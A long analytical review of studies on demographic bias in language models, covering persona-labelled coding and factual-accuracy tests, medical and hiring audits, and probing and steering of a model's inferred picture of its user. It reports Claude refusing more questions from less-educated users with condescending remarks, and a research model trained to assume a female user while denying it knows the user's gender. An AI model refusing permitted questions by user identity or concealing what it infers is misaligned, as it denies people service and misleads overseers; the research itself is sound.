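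Programming problems give a better measure of quality because a program either passes its tests or fails. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B on 1,055 such problems. The labelled prompts described the user in the third person, as a developer the model was assisting. The 18 descriptions combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders and two levels of experience. A neutral prompt gave no description.

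Gemini solved 67.6 per cent of the problems with the neutral prompt and 66.0 per cent on average with a description. All 18 descriptions scored lower, but they were all compared with the same single run of the neutral prompt, and one lucky run would put every description below it. Only one description, an Indian non-binary junior developer, differed significantly from the neutral prompt, with different results on 118 problems. By a rough calculation from that figure, luck in the neutral run could easily shift the average gap by 0.7 points, so the actual gap of 1.5 points is at best suggestive of a mention effect.

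In GPT-OSS-120B, every description raised the score, by 3.4 to 5.7 points. These figures are less reliable because the model failed to finish about a fifth of its answers, mostly on hard problems. If both results are real, mentioning a personal background helps one model and harms the other, so researchers can't measure the effect in one model and subtract it from another's results.

The descriptions had a much clearer effect on maintainability, a score for how easy the code is to understand and change. Gemini's code averaged 75.6 with the neutral prompt and between 65.8 and about 73.5 with a description. Some of the drop may come from the Portuguese or Spanish greetings and comments that Gemini added for Brazilian and Spanish developers, because extra lines can affect the score.

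On correctness, the description closest to the neutral prompt is a senior male developer from Spain, 0.2 points away. On maintainability, the senior Indian developers are closest. Neither result is a reason to think that Gemini assumes its users are Spanish or Indian, because this comparison can only find identities that the researchers tested, and Gupta and colleagues did not include an American developer.

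### Factual accuracy with and without a biography

Some labels lower the quality of an answer far more than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on two sets of multiple-choice questions: 817 from TruthfulQA, which is designed to catch common misconceptions, and 1,000 from science exams. A short biography of the user came before each question, except in the control condition.

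On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 were all significantly less accurate for users with little education, and for users whose first language was not English, than with no biography. On the science questions, the drop for less educated users was clear in Claude, weaker in Llama 3 and not significant in GPT-4. Accuracy fell most for users who had little education and were also non-native English speakers. Claude refused to answer almost 11 per cent of the questions from these users, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. One refusal included the claim that the question seemed outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

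Overall, the models treated anonymous users much as they treated educated ones. GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed about as well for highly educated users as for anonymous ones, whether the educated user's biography placed them in the United States, China or Iran. Claude was more accurate for an educated American man and for educated Chinese users than for anonymous users, but less accurate for educated Iranians.

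If answers to educated users are close to the baseline, the models may assume an educated user by default. But an exam question in correct English already suggests an educated user, so the control condition gave the models some information about the user. The models may also answer as well as they can unless something in the prompt lowers the standard. An educated user's biography would not lower it, so the results could stay close to the baseline without the models assuming anything about the user. Claude did better for some educated users than for anonymous ones, which counts against a simple version of this explanation because its anonymous answers were not its best.

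Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that their biographies, many of which a language model wrote, may be caricatures and so exaggerate the differences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found smaller differences using shorter labels and a newer model in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the TruthfulQA questions after a plain statement of one of 18 identities, such as high school student, Muslim or senior citizen. Accuracy differed by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities. It was generally higher when no identity was stated, at 80.3 per cent.

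They also trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input, to tell true answers from false ones. The best probes were right 86 to 87 per cent of the time, whichever identity the prompt stated. The model therefore seems to have had the information needed to choose the true answer under every label, and the label affected whether the model used it. This makes it less likely that the labels worked by confusing the model about the facts.

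Zhang and colleagues tested whether their results held for more natural wording by using three statements from real chatbot conversations. "I am interning at a company" changed accuracy by 0.8 points from the unlabelled baseline, "As a father" by 0.9, and "I was born in 1985" by 2.1. A year of birth reveals the user's age, so it isn't a perfect placebo label, but age should make no difference to whether a common belief is a myth. If a year of birth can move accuracy by 2 points, a 1-point difference between two labels' effects is very weak evidence about whom the model assumed.

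Zhang and colleagues remove irrelevant statements of identity from the prompt before the model answers. Across four benchmarks and three models, this reduced the differences between identities by 66 per cent on average. On TruthfulQA, it brought Llama's accuracy to 80.5 per cent, almost the same as with unlabelled prompts. The method treats the unlabelled answer as neutral, which is sensible when a question has one right answer, and they restrict it to such questions. If developers applied it to requests for university recommendations, every user would get the unlabelled list, which Kantharuban and colleagues found to be closest to the list for White users.

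### When the anonymous user gets the most dangerous advice

In the accuracy tests, staying anonymous was usually safe, but it can be risky when the right answer depends on something about the user that the prompt leaves out. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-27B, on 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders. They asked each question alone and with each of 16 short biographies, which varied the user's race, gender and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Claude rated each reply for seven kinds of risk, such as encouraging disordered eating.

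High-risk replies were about twice as common when the question came without a biography. This difference was not due only to the mention of an identity, because 70 per cent of the biographies also indicated that the user had an eating disorder or was vulnerable to one. Such information should make a reply more cautious, and safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points on a 100-point scale when a biography included it.

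The questions also contained cues when no identity was stated. Many used slang from eating-disorder communities, which a knowledgeable reader would take as a warning. A model that responds with ordinary weight-loss advice is treating the user as someone who can safely follow it. Unlike a reply about a coding problem, this advice necessarily depends on an assumption about the user, so it is better evidence of a default. It may still reflect a failure to understand the slang more than an assumption that the user is healthy.

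Differences between biographies help separate these possibilities. Users with a low BMI got safer replies than users with a high one, by about 15 points in Gemma and GLM and 25 in Qwen. Women got safer replies than men, and White users got safer replies than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally under 5 points. Wang and colleagues note that this pattern matches the stereotype of eating disorders as an illness of thin White women.

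The unlabelled replies scored 6 to 8 points below the average reply with a biography. If the low-BMI and high-BMI replies are about equally far above and below that average, the unlabelled replies from Gemma and GLM score about the same as their replies to users with a high BMI. Both models may give general dieting advice unless they detect a sign of an eating disorder in the prompt, and they may treat a low BMI as a sign but often not a high BMI or the forum's slang. This explanation is simpler than the one the nearest-label rule gives, which is that both models assume an anonymous user is heavy.

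## Audits of decisions about patients, applicants and borrowers

In the advice audits, the label described the person asking. In much of the research on bias in language models, the model instead makes a decision about someone else, such as a patient, a job applicant or a borrower, so the results don't show who the model assumes its user is.

As with the scored job applications earlier, the unlabelled version shows which group the model treats differently from its default. Suppose two hospitals test different models on the same patients with headaches. Both models recommend a brain scan for 30 per cent of the patients labelled high-income and 20 per cent of those labelled low-income. At the first hospital, the model recommends a scan for 20 per cent of unlabelled patients, so the high-income label raises the rate and the low-income label has no effect on it. At the second, the unlabelled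 figure is 30 per cent, so the low-income label lowers the rate. The gap between the income groups is 10 points at both hospitals, but the first may be giving high-income patients needless scans, while the second may be missing bleeds in low-income patients.

### Emergency patients with and without a label

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, gave nine models descriptions of emergency patients. The preprint used 500 invented cases, each shown once with each of 23 labels and once with no label. *Nature Medicine* published a larger version in April 2025, with 1,000 cases, 32 versions of each and more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a statement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. Half of those cases came from real patients, and 31 of the 32 versions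 had identity labels while the other was a control, according to TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare*.

In the preprint, the version without a label still gave the patient's age, main complaint, relevant history, examination findings and vital signs. One case begins with a 45-year-old patient who has lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. The labelled versions added an identity such as "Black", "unhoused" or "bisexual". The models, which included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B, then answered four multiple-choice questions: whether the case was urgent, how much testing the patient needed, whether to admit the patient, and whether to arrange a mental health assessment.

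Omar and colleagues put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each label moved a model's average answer from its unlabelled average. The table gives the average size of these shifts across all labels, regardless of direction, as a percentage of the scale.

| Question | Model that moved least | Model that moved most |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 | GPT-4o, 2.3 |
| Testing | Gemma 2 9B, 0.3 | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B, 1.2 |
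| Admission | Gemma 2 27B, 1.0 | Phi-3.5 mini, 2.4 |
| Mental health assessment | Gemma 2 9B, 2.2 | Qwen 2 72B, 25.0 |

The shifts in mental health recommendations are far too large to be noise in most of the models. The other shifts are harder to judge because the preprint used a single run of each prompt. If rerunning an identical case changed the urgency answer 5 per cent of the time, chance alone would produce an average shift of about 0.8 points over 500 cases, as large as the smallest shift in urgency.

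In the preprint's combined results for all nine models, Black, unhoused, Native American and transgender patients were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely than unlabelled patients to count as urgent. High-income patients got more advanced testing than unlabelled patients, and low-income patients got less. Gay, lesbian, bisexual, transgender and unhoused patients got mental health recommendations more often, by up to 32 percentage points.

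Omar and colleagues examined cases where at least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment for a labelled patient but not for the unlabelled one. Two physicians found no clinical reason for an assessment in any of them. In four of the five examples in the preprint, including the back injury, "heterosexual" was among the labels that changed the recommendation. These are selected cases, and on average the models recommended assessments much less often for heterosexual patients than for LGBTQIA+ ones. But if the models had already assumed that the patient with the back injury was heterosexual, saying so should have changed nothing. The label may have had an effect because mentioning sexuality in a case about a back injury suggests that it is relevant.

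When Omar and colleagues questioned GPT-4o about 40 such recommendations, its answers explicitly justified 30 by the patient's identity, for instance on the grounds that the group is more vulnerable to mental illness. GPT-4o withdrew 24 of the 40.

### Two baselines in one study

The published study compared models' recommendations with both the unlabelled version and a baseline derived from physicians' judgements. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that models directed patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often than expected from either baseline. In the study's best-known result, models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as clinically indicated, a comparison that uses only the physicians' baseline.

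That figure compares the model's referrals with medical need, so it does not isolate the effect of the label. If physicians would refer 5 per cent of patients, and a model refers 30 per cent of unlabelled patients and 33 per cent of gay ones, it refers gay patients 6.6 times as often as it should but only 1.1 times as often as unlabelled patients. Most of the excess referrals would then occur without the label too. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* restates the figure as six to seven times more often than "other groups", as if it compared groups of patients.

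### Later medical audits

Omar and Eyal Klang, a senior author of the emergency study, also worked on two later audits with a similar design, so the three studies are not fully independent.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 100 invented cases from a digestive-disease clinic. Each case had a control version, which described symptoms, personal and family history, and a physical examination without identifiers, and 33 labelled versions. The models answered four questions about each version. Compared with the control, the odds of a mental health referral were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients, 1.50 times for Black transgender women and 1.49 times for low-income patients. If the models referred 20 per cent of unlabelled patients, an odds ratio of 1.63 would raise the rate to 29 per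 cent. The odds rose for unhoused patients of every race, so race cannot be the main reason for the increase for Black unhoused patients.

For dizziness, the effect was reversed. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, gave twelve models 100 invented cases in a neutral form and with 33 descriptors. They repeated each combination ten times, which makes a chance result much less likely than in the earlier preprint. Mental health referrals were 12.2 percentage points lower for Black transgender women than in the neutral form, and 7.7 points lower for homeless patients. The differences were largest when the diagnosis was unclear, and they shrank when the case contained better diagnostic information.

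The rate fell by 12.2 points, so the models must have been referring at least 12.2 per cent of unlabelled dizzy patients. Dizziness can have psychological causes, whereas a back injury from lifting a box rarely suggests one. A label may therefore have had more room to lower the rate in the dizziness study and to raise it in the back-injury study. The newer models may also have learned to avoid associating marginalised patients with mental illness. Both explanations are guesses, but the reversal shows that a label's effect on one complaint can't be assumed to hold for another.

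*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening* uses the same design to test how models judge a patient's suitability for a drug trial. Across more than 5 million judgements by nine models, labels hardly affected the scores for whether patients met the trial's criteria. On a five-point scale, only the homelessness label moved the average by more than 0.1 from the control, lowering it by 0.121. The same label lowered the score for whether the patient would stick to the treatment by 0.595, and the score for having the necessary resources by 0.715. Apparently the models relied on identity mainly where they had no fixed criteria to apply.

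The eligibility score for transgender women was 0.008 below the control, and the score for White men was 0.036 above it, so "transgender woman" was closer to the control than "White man". This is probably because the models applied the trial's criteria and made little use of the patient's identity.

A neutral prompt is a baseline only if it asks the same question as the labelled prompts. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven chatbots, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on childhood obesity. Their neutral prompts described one child and asked about that child's risk, and the researchers scored the quality of the answer. The identity prompts described two children and asked which had the higher risk. The chatbots chose the low-income child over the high-income one in 40 of 42 decisions. The neutral answers can't show whether the chatbots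 raised their estimate for low-income children or lowered it for high-income children, because the neutral prompts didn't ask them to choose between two children.

### Why an unlabelled patient is not a neutral one

An emergency doctor can usually see a patient's approximate age and apparent sex, so a prompt that mentions only a "45-year-old patient" omits something the doctor would normally know. A good decision may also depend on the patient's sex. A young woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test, so it is medically appropriate for a model to recommend one more often when the prompt says "woman".

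A patient description can suggest an identity even without a label. Sorich (2026) found that two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, often followed racial and gender stereotypes when they wrote 36,000 descriptions of patients with common conditions. If a model associates a disease with Black women, the symptoms alone may lead it to treat an unlabelled patient as a Black woman. Adding the label "Black woman" would then change the model's response little for that disease, but perhaps a great deal for another, and an average over many complaints would hide both results. A model may also associate chest pain at 70 with a different sort of patient from chest pain at 25.

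Whether a difference from the unlabelled version counts as bias depends on both the label and the decision. A doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient with pneumonia who would be sent home to rest if they had housing, so the unlabelled admission rate is the wrong standard for that decision. Sexual orientation has no bearing on a back injury, so the unlabelled answer is a sensible standard there. Omar and colleagues accept that depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ and unhoused people, but argue that this does not justify such a large increase in mental health recommendations. The physicians' reviews support that argument, at least for the cases reviewed.

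### When the reference is a named person

Other audits compare every group with one chosen group. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, for example, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, including whether to approve a mortgage, offer a job or grant parole. "Yes" was always the favourable answer. Each prompt stated an age from 20 to 100 and either stated a race and gender or implied them with a name.

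They measured each group against a white man of 60. With *p* as the probability of "yes",

score(*g*) = ln[*p*(*g*) / (1 − *p*(*g*))] − ln[*p*(reference) / (1 − *p*(reference))].

This score is measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 1 means that where the reference person has a 50 per cent chance of a "yes", a member of the group has a 73 per cent chance. Tamkin and colleagues did not leave the reference person unlabelled. They chose white and male as historically privileged categories, and age 60 because it was statistically convenient.

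The audit set its zero point at the treatment of one particular man. Women, non-binary people and non-white people mostly scored above zero, and people over 60 scored lower than younger people. With this reference point, the audit can't show whether Claude 2.0 treated Black applicants better than an applicant of unstated race, treated white applicants worse, or did both. Feld and colleagues criticised the same choice of reference in economics.

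In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) adapted 65 of the scenarios, which include loan applications and promotions, and added the missing version, with race and gender removed. They compared this version of each scenario with eight labelled copies, one for each combination of two genders and four races. On average, a label moved the answer by 1.34 logits in Qwen2.5-7B and by 3.85 in GPT-4.1. Qwen was, on average, more likely to answer "yes" when the prompt stated a race and gender. This looks like a mention effect, which a comparison between labelled people would not detect.

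A shift of 3.85 logits could take the probability of "yes" from 50 to 98 per cent, or from 99 to 99.98, so the averages alone don't show how many decisions changed. The unlabelled copies also referred to the person as "they", which readers may take as a sign that the person is non-binary, and a model might too. It is hard to write a paragraph about someone in English without choosing a pronoun, but this problem doesn't arise when the label describes the user, who is "I".

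The unlabelled copies changed the verdict on a popular remedy. Tamkin and colleagues had found that telling Claude 2.0 to ignore demographic details, and to decide as if it had seen a version without them, nearly eliminated the differences between groups. Christian and Mazor gave their models similar instructions, which also reduced the differences between groups, though not completely. But the answers moved further from those the models gave when the details were really absent:

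| Average distance from the unlabelled answer, in logits | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Comparing only the groups would have made these instructions look partly successful. The unlabelled copies show that the models treated the groups more equally but did not return to the decisions they made without identity labels. Giving the models the answer they had produced for the unlabelled copy did work. They mostly adopted it, and the group differences were no longer significant, but any error in that answer would usually carry over.

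Some audits have neither an unlabelled person nor a fixed reference. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of Chinese models, describes each patient in 32 ways that all state sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) labelled the user instead. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B gave career advice to people who stated one of eight combinations of age, gender and birthplace, such as "a younger male immigrant professional". The researchers compared all 28 pairs of combinations.

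GPT-4 used 0.73 hedging expressions, such as "might" or "perhaps", per 100 words for younger US-born men and 0.40 for older US-born women. The study had no unlabelled user for comparison, so this could mean that GPT-4 is more tentative than usual with younger men or more confident than usual with older women. The difference may also be due to chance. The study compared 28 pairs of groups on four measures in two models, so about 11 of the 224 tests would reach the usual 5% threshold for significance even if identity had no effect. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues did not correct for this, and they describe their results as exploratory.

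### Job applicants and borrowers

Hiring audits usually compare names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for example, uses 24,024 pairs of applicants with typically Black and typically white names. It follows the design of an earlier field experiment with real employers and compares the two groups only with each other.

A version described as a "control" may still carry an identity label. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compares Indian applicants whose surnames are associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection, with applicants who have "control surnames". These come from outside the protected category but still give the model information about the applicant. The audit found no overall difference between the two sets. In one case, though, a DeepSeek model gave two surgeons, "Rahul Damor" and "Rahul Tiwari", the same score of 72, then scored Damor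 at 30 and Tiwari at 70 after the researchers removed some details from both profiles.

*HALF* (2025) includes an unlabelled applicant. It takes 500 pairs of job adverts and CVs from a technology jobs platform, removes names, pronouns and references to ethnicity, and asks models to admit or reject the applicant. Six other versions of each CV open with a phrase such as "Arab female software engineer". Few people begin a CV this way, so the models may react to the odd opening as well as to the identity.

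A CV may still reveal an applicant's identity after the name is removed. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) started with 100 neutral CVs for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 versions by adding details associated with an ethnicity and gender, such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The 18 models could accurately identify the intended groups without a name, and they favoured the details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, so an anonymous CV that mentions fluent Tamil is a poor unlabelled baseline for an audit of ethnicity.

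A CV with no languages or hobbies avoids that problem but also contains less information. If adding them raises the score, the reason may be that the CV is fuller. *Beyond the Name* (2026) includes a preference for more complete content among the distortions that audits can mistake for bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the format of an audit can affect results as much as identity does.

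Lending differs because loan applications normally carry no identity labels. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examines a US lender's automated system, which is not a language model. The law forbids lenders to collect applicants' protected characteristics, so the auditors had to infer them from names. If a language model did the same job, an audit that added "Black" to loan applications would test prompts that the lender should never send. Unlabelled applications would be closer to those the model handles, and details that act as proxies for race could still bias its decisions.

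## Direct evidence of whom a model takes the user to be

Researchers can ask a model directly who is writing instead of comparing labels, as Panda, Patel and colleagues did in *DAIQ* (2025). They gave 18 models 212 questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, such as "How do I improve my credit score?", and asked them to describe the person behind each one. They had removed any questions that contained names, pronouns or cultural references. In an ordinary chat that person is the user, but here the model describes them in the third person.

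The prompt told the model to reason through clues in the question and then choose between two options in each of five categories: male or female, White or Black, low or high income, urban or rural, and low or high education. It did not list "unknown", but the model could still decline to choose. The *response rate* is the share of questions for which the model chose an option. Panda and colleagues consider 0 per cent ideal, because the questions give no real evidence for either option.

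GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 chose an option almost every time in all five categories, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Larger models did not consistently guess less than smaller ones. Most models guessed education, income and location more readily than gender or race. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, named a level of education for more than 95 per cent of questions but rarely named a gender or race.

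Nearly all the guesses about race were "White", and the models mostly took the person to be urban, well-off and educated. Guesses about gender were more mixed. In a follow-up analysis of three models, GPT-4.1 Mini guessed "male" for 157 questions and "female" for 53, compared with 105 and 64 for Llama 3.3 70B and 57 and 82 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also treated "female" as what linguists call the marked category. They often gave little or no reason for guessing "male", but justified "female" by pointing to something in the question, such as an interest in care, teaching or planning.

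These guesses resemble the White, male default that Tan and Lee inferred from label distances, but they depended heavily on the prompt. When Panda and colleagues instead told the models not to rely on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if there were no clear clues, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, and most of the remaining guesses were that the person was highly educated. Because the two instructions were added together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Either way, the original response rates are a better measure of how readily a model obeys an instruction to choose than of what it assumes when nobody asks.

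A forced choice between White and Black also hides how strongly a model leans. White Americans outnumber Black Americans by more than four to one, so anyone trying to be right as often as possible would answer "White" every time. In *The Personality Trap*, models invented people from answers to a personality test and were not restricted to those two options. GPT-4o still made 99 per cent of the people White, and GPT-3.5 made 89 per cent White. GPT-3.5 made 91 per cent of its characters women, while GPT-4o made only 26 per cent women. Although these people were fictional, the results resemble the guesses about users, which also lean consistently towards White but vary in gender from model to model.

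### Why a guess may not affect the reply

A model can explain how to improve a credit score without settling who is asking. If it is then made to guess who the user is, the guess is no evidence that the user's identity affected the explanation. The guess is even weaker evidence with Panda and colleagues' prompt, which has the model write out supposed clues before it chooses. The choice then depends partly on text that an ordinary reply doesn't contain.

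Informal tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 in August 2026 suggest that a model can infer large differences between users but barely change its answers. In one test, two invented users asked the same question about salary. One had mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other double shifts and trouble heating a flat. When asked afterwards, Gemini estimated the first user's income at roughly ten times the second's, but the salaries it had recommended differed by only about 2 per cent. Book recommendations varied more. A cheerful message with emojis led to more romance novels, and a blunt one led to more science fiction and thrillers.

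One explanation is that developers have trained these models to ignore a user's apparent identity where using it would look like discrimination, but not where it would look like good service. The tests were small, though, and emojis may suggest that a writer likes light reading, whatever their gender. If this explanation is right, salary advice would stay close to the baseline under every label, even if the model had formed a definite view of its user.

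Panda and colleagues tested the link between guess and reply more systematically, for gender in three models. For each question, they collected one reply with no gender stated, one for a man and one for a woman, and checked whether the unlabelled reply was closer to the version that matched the model's own guess. They report that it was, whether the model had guessed "male" or "female". This is a better design than averaging distances over all questions. If "man" were just an uninformative label, the reply for a man would be closest to the unlabelled reply on every question, including those where the model had guessed "female".

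However, the published distances would make more sense as similarities, where higher means closer. The averages lie between 0.89 and 0.97, and the gaps between matching and non-matching replies are at most 0.03. On the usual cosine scale, a distance of 0.9 would mean that two answers to the same question had almost nothing in common. Yet the replies that Panda and colleagues print are close to paraphrases of each other, and GPT-4o mini's average distances in Tan and Lee's study were about 0.1. If the figures are similarities, the unlabelled replies were closer to the version that did *not* match the guess, which is the opposite of the reported result. Someone should repeat the analysis before anyone relies on it.

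A model's refusal to guess who the user is doesn't show that it assumes nothing about them. Developers can train a model to refuse questions about its user's race without changing how it tailors advice. A study that relied only on guesses would then find no assumptions, even if they still shaped the model's advice.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers. A *linear probe* tries to read one fact, such as the user's gender, from such a list. If **h** is the list and *c* is a possible answer, the probe calculates

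score(*c*) = **w**(*c*) · **h** + *b*(*c*)

and picks the answer with the highest score. In other words, it multiplies every number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Researchers find the weights and constants by training the probe on examples where they know the answer. If it then works on new examples, the information is present in the model's activity, although the model may not be using it.

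In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) applied probes to three instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. A program played the user, opening with a greeting that either stated an identity or didn't, and then asking for advice six times. The user mentioned things like bread, water and watching films in neutral conversations, and things associated with a particular group in the others, such as miso soup for Asian people or beer for men.

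At several points the researchers added the words "I think the race of this user is" (or gender, age or socio-economic status). They then recorded a probe's prediction, which could be a group or "no information", and which group's name the model gave the highest probability as the next word. They also asked questions to which the user's identity was relevant, such as which authors come from "my ethnic background", and counted the replies that mentioned exactly one group.

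A neutral conversation with no stated identity is an unlabelled baseline. The table gives percentages for the end of these conversations, calculated by subtraction from the published results.

| Reading | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe picks man / woman | 61 / 36 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Likeliest word is male / female | 25 / 76 | 0 / 100 | 85 / 16 |
| Reply mentions only men / only women | 20 / 20 | 8 / 18 | 21 / 9 |
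| Probe picks White / Black | 8 / 28 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Likeliest word is White / Black | 2 / 98 | 100 / 0 | 2 / 94 |
| Reply mentions only White / only Black people | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 31 |

The probes found almost no sign that Llama and OLMo assumed a gender or race for the user. This supports the view that a model often assumes no particular identity when a prompt doesn't state one, in which case the nearest label doesn't reflect an assumption. Gemma's probe usually did indicate a gender, but its readings became more random as the conversation went on, so they may be weak evidence.

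The most likely words point to a White woman in Llama, a Black woman in Gemma and a Black man in OLMo, which doesn't fit a shared White, male default. This measure is also a forced choice, because one word must always be the most likely. Its ranking may depend more on how often each word follows similar phrases in the training text than on anything about the user. The measures also give different results within a single model. In Gemma, the probe leans towards men, the most likely word is usually female, and the replies mention men and women equally often.

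Most surprisingly, OLMo mentioned only Black people in 31 per cent of its replies to users who had not stated their race, and it almost never mentioned only White people. The wording of the questions probably explains this, because in American English, people who ask about health risks in "my racial group" are more likely than average not to be White. OLMo also tended to discuss Black people when the user had stated another race.

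For age, the probe picked "child" in 90 per cent of Llama's neutral conversations and all of Gemma's. Tan and Lee tested models of similar sizes from the same two families, and "middle-aged" was the nearest label for most of their models, although in their study the label described a character, not the user. The probe result is not convincing evidence of a default either, because a message like "I often eat bread, it's my favorite food" sounds rather like something a child would write.

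### What the probes found when the conversation contained cues

After conversations about things associated with Asian people, the probe classified the user as Asian in 99 per cent of cases in Gemma, up from 7 per cent in neutral conversations. In Llama, the share rose from 0 to 25 per cent. Neither model answered "Asian" when the user asked "What is my race?", but Llama's answers to the less direct questions did reflect an Asian identity. It mentioned only Asian people in 26 per cent of these replies, compared with 2 per cent after neutral conversations. For instance, when asked for a story about the user at a festival "from my culture", it described Korean street food and K-pop.

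Gemma showed the reverse pattern. Its probe picked "Asian" almost every time, but just 0.2 per cent of its replies to the less direct questions mentioned only Asian people. This count misses some tailored replies, because Gemma sometimes chose a fitting festival, such as Lunar New Year, without naming the group. The contrast with Llama still shows that a strong probe reading is a poor predictor of how much an inferred identity will show in the reply.

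Cues could also outweigh a label. When users told Gemma that they were White and then talked about things associated with Asian people, the probe classified them as Asian in 68 per cent of cases and as White in 32 per cent. Llama's probe picked the wrong gender in up to 39 per cent of conversations where the user's interests clashed with their stated gender. A label at the start of a long prompt may therefore change the reply very little because later details outweigh it. A researcher who missed this would wrongly conclude that the model had assumed the labelled identity by default.

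All these probe readings have the same weakness as the guesses that Panda and colleagues collected. The words "I think the race of this user is" prompt the model to infer a race, so its activity after those words may differ from its activity during an ordinary reply.

### Steering

Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by changing the activity and watching the reply. In *steering*, they add the probe's weights for a chosen group to the activity while the model writes:

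**h**′ = **h** + *N* × **w**(*c*)

Neplenbroek and colleagues changed ten of the later layers in each model. The number *N* sets the strength of the change. They used 1 for Llama, 2 for OLMo and 200 for Gemma, whose probe weights were about a hundred times smaller.

When a user's interests clashed with their stated identity, steering towards the stated identity made that group's name the most likely word in more than 77 per cent of conversations, and the models mentioned it more often in their replies. If *N* was too large, the reply broke down into little more than the group's name. These results show that the direction found by the probe can influence what a model writes, but not that it was shaping the reply before anyone intervened.

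Removing an assumption would be a better test of whether it had mattered. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried this by steering models towards "no information" in conversations where the user had mentioned stereotyped interests but stated no identity. The models then generally mentioned the stereotyped group *more* often in answers to the less direct questions. The probe may have learned to recognise a bare greeting, since its "no information" examples were messages such as "Hi, can I ask you some questions?" If so, steering could have made the conversation seem more like the start of a chat without removing the inferred identity. Until a method can reliably remove that identity, steering can't show whether a default was responsible for an unlabelled reply.

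### A model trained to assume a female user

It is hard to tell when a method has missed something in an ordinary model, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created a case where the answer is known. They trained Gemma 2 9B on first-person questions where gender matters, on topics such as health and lifestyle, paired with answers that suited a woman. The training text never stated that the user was female, so the model had to infer this from the answers. They also trained it to deny knowing the user's gender.

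After training, the model did about as well on new two-answer questions, where the right answer depended on the user's gender, as the original Gemma did when the prompt stated the user's gender. When asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. Researchers who relied on asking models to guess would have concluded that it had no default.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) then checked whether the assumption was visible in ordinary replies. The researchers gave the original and retrained models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and used two automated methods to look for systematic differences between the replies. Both methods found that the retrained model wrote shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself, but neither found the assumption about gender.

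The model still made the assumption, as its answer about what to wear to a wedding showed. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to reveal a gender assumption. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 replies to each of these from both models and had another model judge whether each reply assumed the user was a woman. Fewer than 7 per cent of each model's replies did, with no significant difference between the models. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave similar results.

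The exceptions show how subtle the evidence can be. When asked for safety tips for a Morocco travel guide, the retrained model gave advice beginning "As a woman" in one reply, but about 70 per cent of its replies to that prompt contained no such sign. The judge was also inconsistent. It counted the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one reply and as general advice in a nearly identical one.

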